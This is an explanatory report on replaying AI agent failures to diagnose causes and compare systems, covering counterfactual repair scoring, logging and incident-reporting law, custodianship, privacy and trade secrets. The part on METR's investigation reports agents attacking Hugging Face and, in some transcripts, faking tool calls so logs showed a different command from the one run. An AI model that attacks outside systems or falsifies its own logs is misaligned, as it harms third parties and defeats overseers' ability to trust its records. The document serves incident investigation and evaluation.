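After ruling out these explanations, an evaluator may want to know which decision made the difference. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a model can find and repair the decisive mistake in another agent's run. The agents work in a simulated online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. The researchers restore the shop to its state just before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue on its own five times.

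They then do the same with the agent's original action, as a *placebo*. If aₜ is the original action at step t and a′ is the replacement, the score is

repair(t, a′) = success rate after a′ − success rate after aₜ

The placebo is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps with the original action, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a diagnosing model would get credit for these recoveries.

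In one failed run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email, or no email that met the requirements. Seven diagnosing models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five after the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed in all five continuations. After the placebo at that step, the agent succeeded in three of five, so Gemini's correction made the outcome worse.

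Over 62 failures, the best diagnosing model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points. The 13 models form 78 pairs, and none of the differences between them remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The failures all come from one simulated shop, and 41 of the 62 come from the same agent, so the method is more useful to other evaluators than the ranking is.

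Canale and Soulis also point out that a successful repair does not identify the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step may work, so the score shows where one action can still change the outcome.

An evaluator could adapt this method to compare two systems by putting the candidate's action into the source system's run. Suppose that in the kettle case the source system starts by searching for the name and refunds the wrong order in 60% of runs, while the candidate starts by looking up the customer and does so in 5%. If the source system starts with the candidate's lookup instead and then continues by itself, it refunds the wrong order in 10% of runs. The choice of first action would then account for most of the difference.

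A cause may also lie in what the agent had read or done earlier. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose a reporting standard for such explanations. Researchers who blame a failure on something in the agent's history should restore the agent's surroundings at that moment, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. If a saved note about a £90 kettle supposedly misled the shop's agent, the evaluator would remove the note, leave the database unchanged, and see whether wrong refunds became rarer. Instead of removing text, an evaluator could correct a mistake, attribute the same words to a different speaker, substitute harmless text of the same length, or deliberately insert an error.

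The conversation history has to match the state of the environment. If the evaluator rewrites the conversation to show that the agent refunded order 1041, but the database still shows a refund on order 1042, the agent faces a situation that could never have occurred.

The proposal also requires researchers to measure how faithfully they restored the surroundings. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show why by running a fixed script, instead of a model, from 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored five copies of each state. The copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed this, because all five copies of each state behaved identically. The mismatch arose because the saved states lacked the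 environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

Besides checking that copies agree with each other, evaluators therefore have to compare a restored run with the original, as Gonuguntla did with her control branches. The missing random numbers never changed the final grade in this test, so the test doesn't show how much such errors matter in practice. Exact agreement may be impossible for a model on another company's servers. In that case, Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept evidence that the results of restored and original runs differ by no more than a margin the researchers set in advance.

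### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Before running anything, write down which of the three claims the test should support, what counts as harm and how large a difference would matter.
2. Collect incidents from both systems' deployments, and add similar situations chosen without regard to either system's failures. Mark the incidents that became public before the candidate's release.
3. Rerun the source system from each restored starting point and check that the surroundings respond as they did in the original run. Repair or drop the incidents that fail this check.
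4. Give both models the same scaffolding and permissions, or test both complete products, and say which.
5. Run both systems several times on each incident, then spend any remaining budget on more incidents. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses five runs per task and excludes those that ended for technical reasons, such as exhausted credit. Report how many runs each system lost in this way.
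6. Add altered copies that keep the hazard and harmless versions that lack it.
7. Let code decide whether harm occurred if it can. Otherwise, hide the systems' names from the judge and measure the judge's errors separately for each system.
8. Report harm, safe completion and unfinished tasks separately for A's incidents, B's incidents and the neutral situations, with margins of error calculated across incidents. If each system does better on the other's incidents, they have different weak spots, and only the neutral situations can show which is safer.

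## Who would keep, share and rerun the recordings?

A fair comparison of two companies' systems needs incidents from both, and nobody currently collects them. Suppose the kettle shop bought its support agent from company A. The shop and A hold the log, while company B controls the candidate system. The log also contains the orders of two customers, one of whom never contacted the shop. A doesn't want B to see its failure, B doesn't want to take a test that its competitor chose, and the customers never agreed to let anyone share their details.

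### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logging. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, requires "high-risk" systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include safety components of some regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as hiring or policing, but not an ordinary refund agent. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most of these systems the article doesn't require them to contain the inputs. A log with the time of every decision but not the text behind it could arguably comply.

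The exception is software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Its log must contain the input data for any search that produced a match. If the police arrested the wrong person after a false match, an evaluator could run the same image through another company's software. The evaluator would also need the database of faces as it stood that day, but the log only has to identify the database, not include a copy. If a search wrongly found no match, there is no logged image to replay.

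Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Data-protection law can override this minimum. Under Article 21, an authority can obtain a provider's logs through a reasoned request but must treat them as confidential. These articles don't give competitors or researchers access to the logs.

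None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, usually within 15 days. It formally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty will cover few systems before then. Providers don't have to attach logs to their reports, but they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That gives investigators a chance to secure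 the source system for a same-system control.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can also sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to report serious incidents with a root cause analysis, including a description of the inputs, and to keep the documentation for at least five years. A one-page summary of a million-word conversation might satisfy this, but nobody could rerun the conversation from it.

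The 2026 regulation gives much stronger powers to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The office can order a company to provide access to its systems and retain data. During inspections, its officials can copy records, and it can appoint independent experts to help. These powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems built into very large online platforms. In principle, the office could copy A's log and demand access to B's system. But it may use the information only for the purposes of the Act, which doesn't mention running one company's incident on another's product. A replay to check whether B complies might qualify, but a comparison to help shoppers probably would not.

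American rules mostly produce short reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The definition covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, so neither the misdirected £90 nor Replit's deleted database would qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but likewise requires a description.

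The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has had a standing order on reporting automated-vehicle crashes since 2021. Under the June 2025 version, companies must report serious crashes within five days. On the form, they give the road conditions, the speed before impact and a written account. They must also state whether they hold video or other data, but they don't have to attach it.

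| Rule | In force | What authorities receive | Could an evaluator rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logging | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs, on request | Only if the operator chose to record inputs, apart from biometric matches |
| AI Act, incident reports | August 2026, with little effect before December 2027 | A report | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Since 2025, voluntary | A report that describes the inputs | No |
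| AI Office's powers | Since 2026 | Copies of records and access to systems | Yes, if the recording exists |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A short statement | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A short statement | No |
| US crash-reporting order | Since 2021 | A form and a written account | No, but it could support a rough reconstruction |

Even a complete technical log may leave out what the people involved saw and did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or weak oversight. If a manager had approved the kettle refund, an evaluator would need to know what the manager saw beforehand.

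### Why incident catalogues can't fill the gap

Public catalogues contain even less than the official reports. The AI Incident Database groups press reports about the same event under one number and names the companies and people involved. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories automatically, which can produce errors like the one in its Replit entry.

These entries are useful for finding patterns and choosing incidents to rebuild. They can rarely be rerun because journalists don't have the system prompt, the tool definitions or a copy of the database, and the companies that do rarely publish them. Catalogues of software flaws are easier to work from because an entry normally names the affected versions and an investigator can often download one, but people outside the developer can't download old versions of most commercial AI models.

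A catalogue of incidents could help future evaluators without publishing any private data. For each one, it could list whether a recording exists, who holds it and when they plan to delete it. It could also store a hash of the recording so that evaluators could detect later edits.

### Six days with OpenAI's transcripts

Outside researchers have received the logs of one major incident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits for METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

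The researchers could read the record of the incident but couldn't properly rerun it, because they had no access to the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a model that has just broken into another company is sensible, but it prevents researchers from rerunning the incident on the same system as a control. A custody rule could require the developer to keep a working copy in isolation for investigators.

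The investigation also shows how hard it is to know whether a log is complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the limits of this set, the company searched more broadly for any agent that had used the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. To check coverage, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Any custodian could check one record against another in this way.

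Some evidence was missing or false. Two days before the main message board appeared, OpenAI had replaced the server that hosted an earlier one, which erased the old messages. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked tool calls so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. All the successful fakes that the researchers found were small, obvious experiments. But a candidate given such a transcript would still start from a false history, so the recorder has to run where the agent can't reach it.

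The researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. An organisation that handles many such logs will need its own computing budget and models from several companies to analyse them.

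METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The researchers stand by those conclusions but acknowledge that they knew while drafting that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, a problem for any investigator who needs an invitation. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that if companies won't voluntarily grant the kind of access the NTSB has, lawmakers should consider compelling them to do so after sufficiently severe incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*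 reports a milder proposal from METR, which wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

### How aviation gets people to share their mistakes

Aviation authorities persuaded people to report their own errors by promising not to punish most of those errors. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report unsafe events, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, which makes it easier for pilots to trust it with reports of their own errors.

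These accounts resemble entries in an AI incident catalogue, and nobody could load one into a simulator. But airlines also share measurements. Since 2007, they have been able to send data from routine flights to a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and compares airlines without naming them. An airline can see how often its aircraft approach a runway too fast compared with the industry average, but it can't see a particular competitor's rate. The FAA may not use data from an approved monitoring programme to penalise the airline or its staff, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

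A scheme like the airlines' would be harder for AI companies to agree on, because they would be handing over evidence about the products they sell. Airlines pool data about how they fly aircraft that they buy from a few manufacturers. Anonymity would also defeat part of the purpose, since an industry average might show company A that its agent makes too many wrong refunds but wouldn't help the shop choose between A and B. Privacy would be harder to protect too, because a chatbot log may consist almost entirely of medical history or private messages, which aren't in a record of an aircraft's speed and height.

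### Four ways to organise it

| Arrangement | Who sees the recordings? | Who runs the candidates? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set of cleaned cases | Everyone | Anyone | Developers can train on the cases, and cleaning can remove the cause of the harm |
| Trusted custodian | The custodian and possibly the candidates' developers | The custodian | Companies may refuse to contribute |
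| Sealed cases run by companies | Every participating company | Each company tests its own system | A company can report only its best results |
| Official investigator | The investigator and appointed experts | The investigator or a laboratory | It can handle few cases and needs legal powers |

A public set is the easiest to start and to check. Anybody can repeat the test, find a faulty case or add a new model. Chatbot users can contribute their own conversations without the company's help, although their copies lack the hidden system prompt. But a public set can include only what the people in the recordings would allow everyone to read, which excludes many of the most serious incidents.

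A custodian could hold the complete logs and publish only the results. But even if the custodian promises confidentiality, testing B's model through B's API sends the whole recording to B's servers, including A's system prompt and the customers' names. The custodian would need either a contract that forbids B from keeping or reading the data, or a copy of B's model on computers that B doesn't control. Using a copy would protect the recording better, but B would have to trust the custodian with a valuable trade secret.

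If companies test their own systems, no model has to leave its owner. The custodian could send each company an encrypted file of cases and release the key only after the company had registered the exact version it would test. The company could still run every case ten times and report the safest run. To discourage this, the custodian could rerun a random sample under supervision. If the company falsified a share f of its results and the custodian checked n of them, the chance of including at least one false result is

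P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the results were falsified, a sample of 20 would include at least one falsified result 64% of the time, and a sample of 60 would include one 95% of the time. The custodian would have to rerun each sampled case several times, because an honest company's model may also behave differently on a second attempt. The arrangement also gives A's system prompts to every competitor that opens the file.

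An official investigator doesn't depend on goodwill to get recordings. In the Washington collision, the NTSB had the recordings, and Lincoln Laboratory had the expertise to run other warning systems on them. The NTSB also lets manufacturers' engineers take part in its investigations but excludes their lawyers and insurers, so it gets technical help without giving up control. Such a body can spend a year on one disaster, but it would not do the same for a minor product failure. Evaluators would need these small, frequent failures to collect enough incidents to rank two products.

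A custodian is best for frequent failures with limited harm, because it can collect cases from several companies and apply the same rules to each. Investigators who can compel access should handle the worst incidents, where the company has the most to hide. Once a custodian has finished with a case, it could publish a cleaned copy of the recording so that others can check its methods.

### Privacy against completeness

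Removing personal details can also remove the cause of an incident. If a privacy filter renames the two customers called J. Marsh "Customer 1" and "Customer 2", any candidate can tell which order to refund. The filter would have to give both customers the same invented name to keep the orders hard to tell apart.

An operator can test a cleaned case by running the source system on both versions before the original leaves its computers. If the wrong refund occurs in 60% of runs on the original and 5% on the cleaned copy, the filter has destroyed the test. Small changes are harder to detect. With n runs on each version and a failure rate p of about 60%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

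1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 runs on each version, the margin of error on the difference between them is almost 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 740 runs on each. The operator could do this for a few important cases but probably not for thousands.

Some recordings will still identify people after filtering. A conversation about a rare illness in a small town can identify someone even if it never names them. A custodian or an investigator should hold these recordings, keep a record of who opens them, and delete them by a fixed date. In aviation, NTSB investigators can listen to a whole cockpit sound recording, but the agency may publish only the relevant parts of a transcript.

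### Lawsuits and trade secrets

An injured customer could use a company's detailed logs as evidence against it. Replaying the recorded incident on another company's system increases this legal risk. In many US states, a person who claims that a product had a defective design must show that a safer alternative was feasible, and a replay in which the other system avoids the harm could help show this. The first company's lawyers might therefore advise it to record less.

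According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm network doubts this will hold in practice. US aviation law gives firmer protection by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about an accident's cause out of lawsuits for damages, but injured people can still seek the underlying evidence. A similar rule for AI could keep a custodian's comparison out of court but not the log itself, so the customer could still commission a replay. Lawmakers would also have to make recording compulsory, because otherwise a company could avoid both the comparison and the lawsuit by keeping no recordings.

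Trade secrets are a better reason for limiting who sees a recording than for withholding it. A's system prompt may be commercially valuable, but a custodian can use it without publishing it. Readers then have to trust the custodian's account, as readers of METR's report do where it paraphrases the agents' reasoning. A second outside team with access to the same files could check a sample of the results.

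### Contracts and leaked tests

Contracts can prevent a comparison even when the recording is available. Oracle's database licences long forbade customers to publish performance tests without permission, a restriction known as a "DeWitt clause" after a computer scientist whose tests had displeased the company. AI companies' terms commonly forbid customers to use a model's output to develop a competing one. If company A ran company B's model on its own incidents and trained its agent on B's better answers, it would probably break such a term. Amazon's cloud terms have been more useful, allowing customers to publish comparisons if they disclose enough to repeat the test and let Amazon test their products in return. Companies that join a replay scheme could accept the same conditions, since each would be both a source and a candidate.

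Test cases can leak into training data. The *Code of Practice* mentions *canary strings*, distinctive pieces of text that evaluators put in their files so that developers can find and exclude those files from training. The strings work only if the developer looks for them and nobody has copied the case without the string. They can't help with the company whose system was recorded, because it already has the incidents and good reason to train on them.

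The most reliable remedy is to use incidents that happened after both companies had finished the versions under test, which requires a steady supply of new incidents. A custodian that receives 20 suitable incidents a month and needs 100 for a comparison has to wait five months, and by then both companies may have replaced their models.
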